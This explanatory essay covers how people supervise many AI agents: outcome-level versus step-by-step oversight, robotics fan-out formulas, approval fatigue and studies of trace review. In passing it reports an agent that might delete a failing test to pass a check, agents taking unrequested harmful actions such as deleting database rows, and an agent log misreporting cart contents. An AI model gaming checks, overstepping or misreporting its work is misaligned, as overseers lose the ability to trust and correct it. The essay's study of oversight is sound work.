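# Supervising Many AI Agents by Specifying Desired World States

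## What does it mean to supervise agents by the result you want?

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws roughly this definition from several older ones. The definition is broad, and the field has no standard one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that a model directs its own process and tool use. Anyone who hands work to an agent has to settle both what should get done, which is OpenAI's focus, and who decides how, which is Anthropic's.

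A fleet is a group of agents, either software or robots, that work under the same person or organisation. A person can supervise a fleet in two basic ways. In agent-level oversight, the person instructs, watches or approves each agent as it works. In outcome-level oversight, the person provides a desired state, which is a description of how the world, or some part of it, should be when the work is done. The person gives no instructions on how to reach that state and judges the result.

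A company might run 200 services, which are separate programs for tasks such as logins, invoices and search. They all keep their data in an old database, and the company wants them all using a new one by Monday, with all tests passing. A test is a small program that runs part of a service and checks whether it works correctly. One engineer has 200 agents for the job, one per service.

Under agent-level oversight, the engineer opens a session with the first agent and tells it to copy the invoice data. The agent proposes a command, the engineer reads and approves it, and the agent returns the output. They then move on to the setting that selects the service's database, run the tests, and sort out an error message. Meanwhile, the other 199 sessions produce their own commands, questions and errors. The engineer sees a great deal and can stop an agent that has misread an instruction before it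 acts, but cannot easily see how far along the company is.

Under outcome-level oversight, an engineer specifies the desired result, such as that by Monday at nine, all 200 services use the new database and pass all their tests. On Monday the engineer sees a list of the services, with perhaps 188 marked green. The list shows exactly which services meet the goal, but the engineer knows very little about how the agents got them there. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes the drawbacks of a similar change at OpenAI, where a team stopped steering its coding agents in live sessions and instead assigned them whole tickets (entries in a shared list of work). The engineers could no longer nudge an agent midway, and some of the results missed the point entirely. They still use live sessions for ambiguous problems and for work that needs strong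 judgement.

### From single actions to standing conditions

Most real supervision falls between these two cases. The engineer can specify more or less of the work in advance, and each row of the table below leaves more of it to the agents than the row above.

| What the engineer specifies | In the migration | What the agents settle |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | "Copy the invoice data with this command, then stop." | Almost nothing |
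| A plan | "Copy the data, switch the setting, run the tests, delete the old copy." | The commands for each step |
| A task | "Move the invoice service to the new database." | The steps and their order |
| A goal | "By Monday all 200 services use the new database and all tests pass." | The tasks, and who does which |
| A condition to keep true | "All 200 services use the new database and pass their tests, from now on." | Also when there is anything to do |

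Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and provides expertise and preferences when it asks. An approver is asked only to approve risky steps. An observer can only monitor.

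The five levels do not correspond to the five rows of the table. Feng and colleagues take a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels, and only the user's involvement changes. So how much a person specifies and how closely that person watches are separate choices, even if they tend to change together.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to agents, also separates how agents are instructed from how they are monitored. Instruction can take the form of atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, or open-ended delegation, in which it may break up an objective and pursue its own sub-goals. Monitoring can be outcome-level, which examines the final result, or process-level, which follows intermediate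 states, the resources the agent uses and its methods. Outcome-level oversight combines open-ended delegation with outcome-level monitoring. Agent-level oversight always involves process-level monitoring and, at its strictest, atomic execution too.

Other combinations exist in everyday products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can type a completion condition after the command "/goal", and the agent keeps starting new turns until the condition holds. The permission settings do not change, so in manual mode the agent still stops for approval before any command they do not already allow. The engineer could therefore state the Monday goal in all 200 sessions and still approve commands one at a time in each. The instructions would belong in the fourth row of the table, but the engineer would spend the weekend much as under agent-level oversight.

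Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) arranges ways of working with Claude Code by what the person hands over. In turn-by-turn work, the person writes every prompt and can hand over only some of the checking. With a goal, the person also hands over the decision of when to stop. With a timer, the agent starts work without a prompt. In what Anthropic calls a proactive loop, no human takes part in real time. Its example is a routine that looks for new bug reports every hour. Each run ends once the agents have dealt with every report they found, but the routine continues until somebody turns it off. This routine is close to the last row of the table, where the person states a condition once and machinery keeps it true.

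### The reconciliation loop

A thermostat is a familiar example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it repeatedly measures the room, compares the reading with the setting, and turns the heating on or off. Nobody has to specify how long the heating should run. If a window blows open in the night, the thermostat needs no new instruction, because its next reading will show the drop in temperature. A program that works this way, repeatedly comparing the actual state with the desired state and acting to close the gap, is called a reconciliation loop.

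The official documentation page *Controllers* uses a thermostat to explain Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines that Google developed and released as open source. Before such systems, administrators managed machines with scripts, which are lists of commands to carry out in order (*The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, 2026). A Kubernetes user instead writes down the desired state, such as three running copies of the invoice service. If the machine running one copy fails, a program called a controller finds only two copies and acts to close the gap by having a third started on another machine. Fussell (2026) uses the same numbers in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question* and points out that the controller is not following a fixed sequence towards a final step.

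This makes the loop resilient to interruptions. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, an account by Google engineers of the three systems they built for this purpose, explains that the controller acts on what it observes rather than on a diagram of which stage it should have reached. If the controller crashes halfway through a repair, it restarts and counts the copies that are running. If it finds two it starts one, and if it finds one it starts two, whatever happened in between. By contrast, when a script stops at its fourth command of seven, somebody has to work out what state it left behind before running it again.

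One loop can also set the target for another. In Kubernetes, a second program, the auto-scaler, watches demand for a service and changes the desired number of copies, say from three to five. The controller underneath then creates the extra copies. Many such loops run at once, each responsible for one aspect of the system, and the whole may never settle because the world keeps disturbing it. Kubernetes treats this as normal. The overall state need not be stable as long as the controllers are running and able to make useful changes.

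The Monday migration partly resembles this type of loop, with 12 services still on the old database where Kubernetes would have one copy missing. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* also compares AI agents to Kubernetes, but more loosely, because in its version people declare the agent itself (its tools, memory and safety constraints) rather than the state of the world. Fussell draws the closer parallel and also explains where it fails. A Kubernetes controller follows deterministic logic that a programmer wrote in advance, so it responds to the same gap in the same way each time, whereas an AI agent relies on a language model's judgement to close the gap.

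The difference shows when something goes wrong. Suppose the search service has moved and one of its tests now fails. A controller can only choose from a short list of responses that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent, with no preset list, may rewrite a query, change the layout of the data, write to the team that owns the service, or even delete the test. Any of these could turn the row green.

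For this reason, a desired state written for agents has to include constraints that one written for Kubernetes can leave out. Somebody who declares a batch job in Kubernetes need not tell the controller to spare the copies of other services, because its code already uses labels to identify its own copies and leaves the rest alone. Anthropic advises users of "/goal" to write such restraint into the condition, which should include one measurable end state, a stated way to prove it, and anything that must not change on the way, such as "no other test file is modified".

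The comparison step of the loop also changes. A controller counts copies, but after a turn of work under "/goal", Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, which returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. This evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it judges the state of the world only from what the working agent has put into the conversation. In its engineering guidance on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of a run, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Claude Code users who want a more direct check can have a script do it after each turn.

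### Runs and checks in symbols

A little notation makes the contrast exact. Number the actions of the whole fleet in the order in which they happen. Let $a_t$ be the $t$-th action, $i_t$ the agent that took it, and $s_t$ the state of the world just afterwards, with $s_0$ the state at the start. A run of $T$ actions is the sequence

$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, s_2, \ldots, a_T, s_T).$$

An end-state check is a function $E$ that depends only on the last state, returning 1 if $s_T$ is acceptable and 0 if not. In the migration, $E$ looks up which database each service uses and runs the tests. Full agent-level oversight applies a check $C(i_t, s_{t-1}, a_t)$ to every action of every agent, to determine whether action $a_t$ was acceptable for agent $i_t$ in state $s_{t-1}$. An invariant is a condition $I$ that must hold throughout, so that $I(s_t) = 1$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$. A sensible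 invariant for the migration would be that every customer record exists in at least one of the two databases.

An invariant must hold at all times, whereas a reconciliation loop restores a condition after it becomes false. When a copy of the invoice service dies, the condition "three copies are running" is false until the controller makes it true again. The loop also has no last state to examine, so its check has to run repeatedly on the current state $s_t$.

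By the definition of $E$, two runs with the same last state receive the same verdict, whatever the agents did on the way. Suppose that in one run the invoice service stays up all weekend, and in another an agent takes it offline all Saturday. The last states $s_T$ differ, because the outage leaves log entries and annoyed customers. But an $E$ that checks only database settings and test results does not detect those differences, so it passes both runs. The outage is a side effect, a change that the goal did not specify and that the goal's author would object to.

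Recording the full run does not by itself turn outcome-level oversight into agent-level oversight. In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on how systems learn from feedback, the learner observes the complete sequence of states under both outcome supervision and process supervision, but only process supervision labels each step as valid or not. The paper also defines a middle case with a label every $k$ steps. For example, an engineer who reads every twentieth command is working with $k = 20$. At $k = 1$ this is nearly full process supervision, and once $k$ reaches the length of the run, no step carries a label.

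If each of the 200 agents takes 100 actions over the weekend, then $T$ is 20,000. Full agent-level oversight requires 20,000 verdicts, reading every twentieth command requires 1,000, and the end-state check requires one, or 200 if the engineer wants an answer for each service. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes an actual run in which 1,000 agents received 60 mathematical statements to prove and almost no guidance on how to prove them. No person can judge every action of a team that size, so whoever starts the run has to decide beforehand what the check on the result will cover and what, if anything, software will check along the way.

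## How many agents can one person direct one by one?

Roboticists studied this question some twenty years before anyone ran many coding agents at once, because they wanted one operator to handle several robots. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots or agents that one person can keep working effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as one way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up.

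Fan-out depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long an agent can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person must attend to one agent to bring it back to acceptable performance. A full cycle for one agent lasts $NT + IT$, and the person is busy with that agent for only $IT$ of it. The rest of the cycle is free for other agents. The most agents the person can serve is therefore the number of stretches of length $IT$ that fit into one cycle:

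$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

If agents run alone for 12 minutes and then need 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12/4 + 1 = 4. The person attends to agent A for the first 4 minutes, then to B until minute 8, C until minute 12 and D until minute 16, when A needs attention again. If a better model lets the agents run for 24 minutes and they still need only 4 minutes each, fan-out rises to 7. But an agent that works twice as long may well leave twice as much to review. If review also doubles, to 8 minutes, fan-out is 24/8 + 1, which is 4 again. If the run grows by a factor $k$ and the review by a factor $m$, the ratio $NT/IT$ is multiplied by $k/m$, so longer runs raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than run time.

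The engineer in the Monday migration has 200 agents. At 4 minutes each, visiting them all once takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, so each agent would have to run alone for more than 13 hours between visits.

### Measuring fan-out with robots in a maze

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tried to test the idea but had trouble measuring neglect time. They put a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in videotapes of people using the robots. Users could see dead ends ahead and redirected the robot before it reached them. They also did not trust the robots to sort out small problems, and gave them shorter goals than the robots could have managed.

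So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, $AT$, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad \text{where } AT = O \cdot IT + NT,$$

and $O$ is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. Dividing through gives $NT/IT + O$, so this version matches the basic formula when $O$ is 1. A car is close to that case, because it is nearly always moving while somebody steers it. (Its neglect time is also tiny, which is why nobody can drive two.) A coding agent that stops and waits for an answer is at the other end, with $O$ near 0. With 12 minutes alone and 4 of attention, the person then has four agents in hand but only three of them working at any moment. Each 4 minutes of attention buys 12 minutes of work, and adding more agents cannot improve on that.

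To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 robots, more than they thought anyone could handle, and counted how many were active on average. They could not observe interaction time because users spend most of it thinking, so they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. If the formula was right, interaction effort should be the same for every type of robot with the same interface.

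Groups of eight people then raced each other, for prize money, to find ten targets. The table gives the mean fan-out for three types of robot in two mazes.

| Robot | 35 percent obstacles | 22 percent obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for its goal and stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles but gets trapped in dead ends | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around the obstacles within its sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 |

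Interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robot types in either maze, as the formula predicts. When the researchers made the interface worse by shrinking the display so that users had to scroll, interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 percent. These results support the formula fairly well, but the robots were simulated and could not crash, and Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less.

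The formula did less well when they changed only the robots' speed. As the bouncing robots got faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, but interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, when it should have stayed constant. They explain this by dividing interaction time into four parts: watching all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Watching and recalling take longer when there are more robots, so interaction time itself depends on fan-out, and the basic formula overestimates how many robots one person can manage. Suppose each agent needs 4 minutes of the person's time, plus half a minute for every other agent. With 12-minute runs, the person can manage three agents, while the basic formula gives four. With 24-minute runs, the person can manage five, because each needs 6 minutes and 24/6 + 1 = 5,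 while the basic formula gives seven.

Other robot measurements are also low. In *Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue experiment, fan-out was 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that could not. Designers still use the formula to decide how many robots to give people. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, applies $AT/IT$ with timings from pilot studies. Each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds, and each intervention took from 5 seconds (relaunching it after charging) to 51 seconds (replanning its route).

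### Agents that wait

The basic formula also requires a person who turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that requirement. They were interested in unmanned aircraft, where earlier simulations had found that one operator could control anywhere from 1 to 12 vehicles, depending on their autonomy. (For ground vehicles the range was 1 to 8.) A vehicle may have to queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. Writing $WT$ for the two kinds of waiting together, they get

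$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

In the running example, a wait of 2 minutes per cycle brings fan-out down from 4 to 3.

An operator who returns to a vehicle also needs time to understand its situation again. Cummings and Mitchell counted this as part of interaction time. Their software recorded when an operator started working on a vehicle, but it could not detect when the operator understood the problem again.

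Twelve people, nine of whom had piloting experience, took part in a test of the formula. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences, with one of four levels of software support. At the lowest level, the operator had a table of times and targets. At the highest, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one.

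Using data from the busier session, Cummings and Mitchell found that the waits lowered estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software support. The drop was still 36 percent at the highest level of automation, where queues should hardly have mattered. Another version of the software flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft and could not effectively control even the four they had. With three people per version, the exact percentages deserve little weight. But it seems very likely that the basic formula overestimates fan-out, and that failing to notice a problem can do more harm than being too busy to deal with it.

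Even without any waits, a person at full fan-out has no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the running example, each agent takes 4 minutes out of every 16, a quarter of the person's time, so three agents take 75 percent. To stay under 70 percent, the person can direct only two agents, half of what the basic formula allows.

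### What the robot can do and what the person thinks it can do

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem that Olsen and Wood had seen in their videotapes. They argue that neglect time confounds the robot's ability with the human's judgement, and they replace it with two quantities: how long a robot can operate self-sufficiently, and how long its supervisor estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between the robot's ability and the supervisor's estimate widens.

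In the running example, an error in either direction hurts. Somebody who trusts a 12-minute agent for only 4 minutes can look after just two agents. Somebody who trusts it for 24 minutes can rotate among seven, but each agent does 12 minutes of useful work and then sits idle for another 12. On average three of the seven are working, no more than with four agents and well-timed visits.

In their experiment, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model came closer. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirms in another test domain that the new model is more accurate. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports significantly more accurate predictions across three experiments and concludes that more autonomy does not raise fan-out unless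 the person's attention is aligned with what the robots can do. All of these results come from one research group, so others still need to test the model, but its central claim fits Olsen and Wood's earlier observation that people stepped in long before their robots needed them.

### Three to five coding sessions

The evidence for software agents is newer and rougher. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that most people at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five simultaneous sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent. Beyond that, productivity dropped. Engineers forgot which session was doing what, jumped between terminals to get agents back on track, and had to debug long tasks that had stalled halfway. Cummings and Mitchell describe much the same problems for aircraft. The figure of three to five is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, because it is a team's impression of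 its own work and was given as the reason for building Symphony, which assigns work through a ticket list.

However, *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Microsoft Research, reports similar numbers from interviews with 14 people who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four, most commonly three. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except that one had also sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

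Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans parallel work, keeps a log for each agent and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, most of whom were fairly new to working this way. Each had 20 minutes for six tickets with the tool and 20 minutes for another six without it. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and completed tickets rose from 4.19 to 5.69. On a seven-point scale, the mental effort of tracking agents fell from 4.63 to 2.75. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, and they were no more successful at redirecting an agent. The tool seems to have reduced watching and recalling, two of Olsen and Wood's four parts of interaction time, but to have helped much less with working out what an agent should do next.

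There are two reasons not to read 3.25 as a measured fan-out. First, nobody in the experiment had to review or merge code, which can take up much of the interaction time in real work. Second, the tickets left little room for more agents. Two of the six required changes to the same file and another two depended on each other, so at most four could proceed at once without conflicts or waiting. Olsen and Wood had the same problem in their early mazes and called it task saturation, meaning that the person can direct more robots but the job has no use for them.

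Usage records show how many agents people run, but not how many they can supervise. Someone running five may be supervising all of them well or ignoring four. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the most Codex agents each user ran at once during one week in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once. Inside OpenAI, 28.6 percent ran five or more at once.

None of these studies measured neglect time and interaction time for coding agents, but Long and colleagues cite estimates that allow a rough calculation. By these estimates, agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Reading all of the code would take at least three and a half times as long as writing it, which would limit a person's fan-out to less than 1.3. Agents also spend time on things that need no reading, such as waiting for tests to finish,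 which raises fan-out somewhat. Even so, a person directing five sessions would probably have to leave a good part of the code unread.

Faster agents reduce fan-out, the number of agents one person can direct, as faster robots did in the maze, where tripling the speed of the simplest robot cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89. The amount of work done per person can still rise as fan-out falls, because one fast agent may get as much done as three slow ones.

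### Which assumptions fail for software agents

The basic formula assumes that all agents are alike, that their tasks are independent, and that the person attends equally well to each agent no matter how many there are.

Unlike agents are easy to deal with. Agent $i$ takes up a share $IT_i/(NT_i + IT_i)$ of the person's time, and the person can cope as long as the shares add up to no more than 1:

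$$\sum_i \frac{IT_i}{NT_i + IT_i} \le 1.$$

If the agent on the search service runs for only 4 minutes before it needs another 4 minutes of help, it takes half of the engineer's time. That leaves room for two ordinary agents, for a total of three.

Dependence between tasks is harder to fix. Of the 16 developers in the experiment by Long and colleagues, 14 had already seen agents make overlapping or conflicting edits. One person they interviewed had found that reconciling such edits took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have. That time is not part of any single agent's $IT$, so the formula leaves it out. The Monday migration is a fairly favourable case because each agent has its own service, but all 200 agents still copy data out of the same old database.

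Agents with separate tasks still compete for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period it can search old records for it, get on with work that does not depend on it, or put a question to the person, who is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question per period. Let $w_i$ be the cost of delaying task $i$ by one period. When two agents both need an answer from the person and have at most one period of other work left, the extra cost of sharing that person is

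$$\frac{\min(w_i, w_j)}{a},$$

which is what it costs to make the less urgent task wait for the person's next free period. If the person is available half the time and the delays cost 1 and 3, the extra cost is 2. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule which considers each task separately is optimal. Their own rule, which works out how each pair of tasks delays each other, cut costs by 18 to 31 percent on average in simulations against three standard rules for when to ask.

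One of their results conflicts directly with the basic formula. An agent with plenty of independent work can run for longer without attention, yet it may ask for help sooner. It loses little by asking early because it can keep working until the answer arrives, whereas an agent with nothing else to do would keep searching the records. The agents therefore spend less time waiting, but the person has more questions to answer.

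The assumption of constant attention looks the weakest. Olsen and Wood's speed test and the unnoticed aircraft are both evidence against it. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests less carefully as they pile up, would also lower the quality of attention even if the minutes per agent stayed the same. These formulas all assume, too, that the person deals with agents individually. Perkins extends the model to group commands, which allow larger teams but make it harder for the operator to observe and direct each member.

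A more basic problem with software agents is telling when neglect time has run out. Olsen and Wood could time their robots because a robot that hit an obstacle stopped moving, and they noted that progress is harder to judge with more intelligent robots. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task may go on writing code, running tests and reporting progress. Suppose its work stops being acceptable after 12 minutes and the engineer checks it after an hour. A stuck robot would have been idle for the other 48 minutes, but the agent has produced faulty work that the engineer must now find and undo, so the wait has also lengthened the interaction time.

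## How well do people check agents step by step?

The fan-out formulas weight every minute of attention equally, but an engineer who spends 4 minutes with an agent may read each command or approve them all without reading. Agent-level oversight is worth the time only if the person notices bad actions, and several studies from 2026 measured how often people do.

### Approving commands one at a time

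The simplest step-by-step check is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or reject a single command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how such prompts lead to approval fatigue. Most commands are harmless, so reading them carefully almost never changes the user's answer. Users start approving commands out of habit, including dangerous ones.

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts by Anthropic's earlier count and 97 percent by its count in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would also approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent were safe, so neither figure by itself shows carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

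In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

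That decline is what approval fatigue would produce, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking anyone as they tire. Fatigue also cannot explain why five out of six testers missed the command early on. This may be partly because they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, and 13.6 percent probably understates how often an engineer guarding a company's own database would catch such a command. Still, harmful actions get past manual approval in real projects. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

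In the Monday migration, each of the 20,000 actions could produce a prompt. If 20 of those commands were dangerous, an engineer who performed like the testers would stop two or three of them, or one at the late-session rate. The engineer would also have plenty of time to tire, because if they took the agents in turn, 150 agents would still be waiting for their first answer when the engineer reached the 50th prompt. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

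### Reviewing a finished run

A person can also read an agent's trace, the record of its steps, reasons and screenshots, after the agent has finished. A trace gives more context than a single prompt, but people checking either are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects such errors to two features of human judgement. People handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and do not easily switch to slower analysis partway through. They are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own.

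*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research interface in which an agent browses the web and the user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and their agents got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of 12 on the aquarium task. Six times, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. One pizza order was a clear case of automation bias. The participant believed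 the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

For the second study, the researchers showed participants completed runs and asked whether each answer was correct. They tried three ways of summarising a run:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a short text with links to screenshots
- a specification, which listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed

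Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. Those who missed an error often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent can choose a sensible sequence of steps but carry one out incorrectly, so people who supervise by following the steps may miss the mistake. The percentages are only suggestive, because participants used each summary on a different set of three tasks. The specification took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

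The researchers then built a new display that linked the specification to the full trace and compared it with the existing one in a controlled study with 12 new participants. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73 percent | 77 percent |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
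| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts of wrong answers caught, which follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, show that the small gain in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. Participants rejected two correct answers with the existing display and none with the new one. The new display seems to have made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes it.

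Reviews took a little under 4 minutes on average, close to the interaction time in the fan-out example. If the agents moved 20 of the 200 services wrongly, an engineer with the participants' success rate would find only 11 of those 20, even after reviewing every run. An engineer who knows the services might do better. But half the answers the participants checked were wrong, whereas only one in ten of the engineer's services would be, and it is harder to stay alert when errors are rarer.

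### Losing track of the work

Both kinds of checking require situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant facts about what is going on. Someone doing a job learns these facts while working, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A person who only supervises has to reconstruct them from the trace, and loses them again after looking away.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly use agents, nearly all of them several times a day. Ten often watched their agents to catch errors, but participants mostly found the traces illegible. If they switched to other work, they lost the context of the run. One person regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Similarly, the aircraft operators in the fan-out research overlooked vehicles in trouble.

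Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term version of this problem in 1983 as the irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The system takes over the routine work people would have practised on and leaves them the rare, difficult cases, which demand the most skill. In a recent study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers using coding agents grew distant from the code they had to review and struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

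### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into one argument. Agents can do damaging or irreversible things, and neither testing beforehand nor reviewing outputs catches every error, so somebody has to judge the intermediate actions as they happen. This takes sustained attention, situation awareness and enough expertise to disagree with the agent. But repeatedly approving prompts dulls attention, passive monitoring weakens awareness, and leaving the work to the agent erodes expertise. Oversight therefore "degrades the overseer", and more capable agents make this worse by leaving the person less to do.

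They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly use human approval to train and evaluate their models. A tired overseer may approve a fluent, confident summary without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour summaries that are easy to approve, and the next overseer will have even less reason to look closely. Their closest evidence is that chatbot users prefer and trust models that readily agree with them, which makes the loop plausible but does not show that it occurs in agents.

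Support for the rest of the argument is also uneven. Anthropic's test and the trace studies measured missed errors directly, with AI agents, but only within single sessions. For situation awareness, the evidence on agents is mostly interviews and users' own accounts. The theory comes from aviation and other automation, including the warning that passive monitors struggle when they have to take over. Lasting loss of skill has the weakest direct support. Bainbridge wrote decades before AI agents existed, and much of the newer evidence concerns other uses of AI, such as an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To test the claim for agents, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and measure how well they could still do the work unaided.

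The argument also doesn't clearly favour outcome-level oversight. Checking step by step causes approval fatigue, but skill fades because the person no longer does the work. An engineer who only looks at Monday's list of green services gets even less practice than one who approves commands.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs will help, but not that these will solve the problem, because they expect explanations to create misplaced trust as well. The controlled trace study supports this expectation. They also say that nobody has yet demonstrated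 the advances needed to make agents so well aligned that they need no oversight.

Their remedies include having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, rotating reviewers between tasks, and making them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. In the migration, this would let the engineer measure the catch rate instead of guessing it, though it would also make it easier for employers to watch their staff.

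### What experienced users do instead

Usage data offers some support for the view that people adapt. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

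Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Consistent with that interpretation, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). But experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, and a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many problems went unnoticed.

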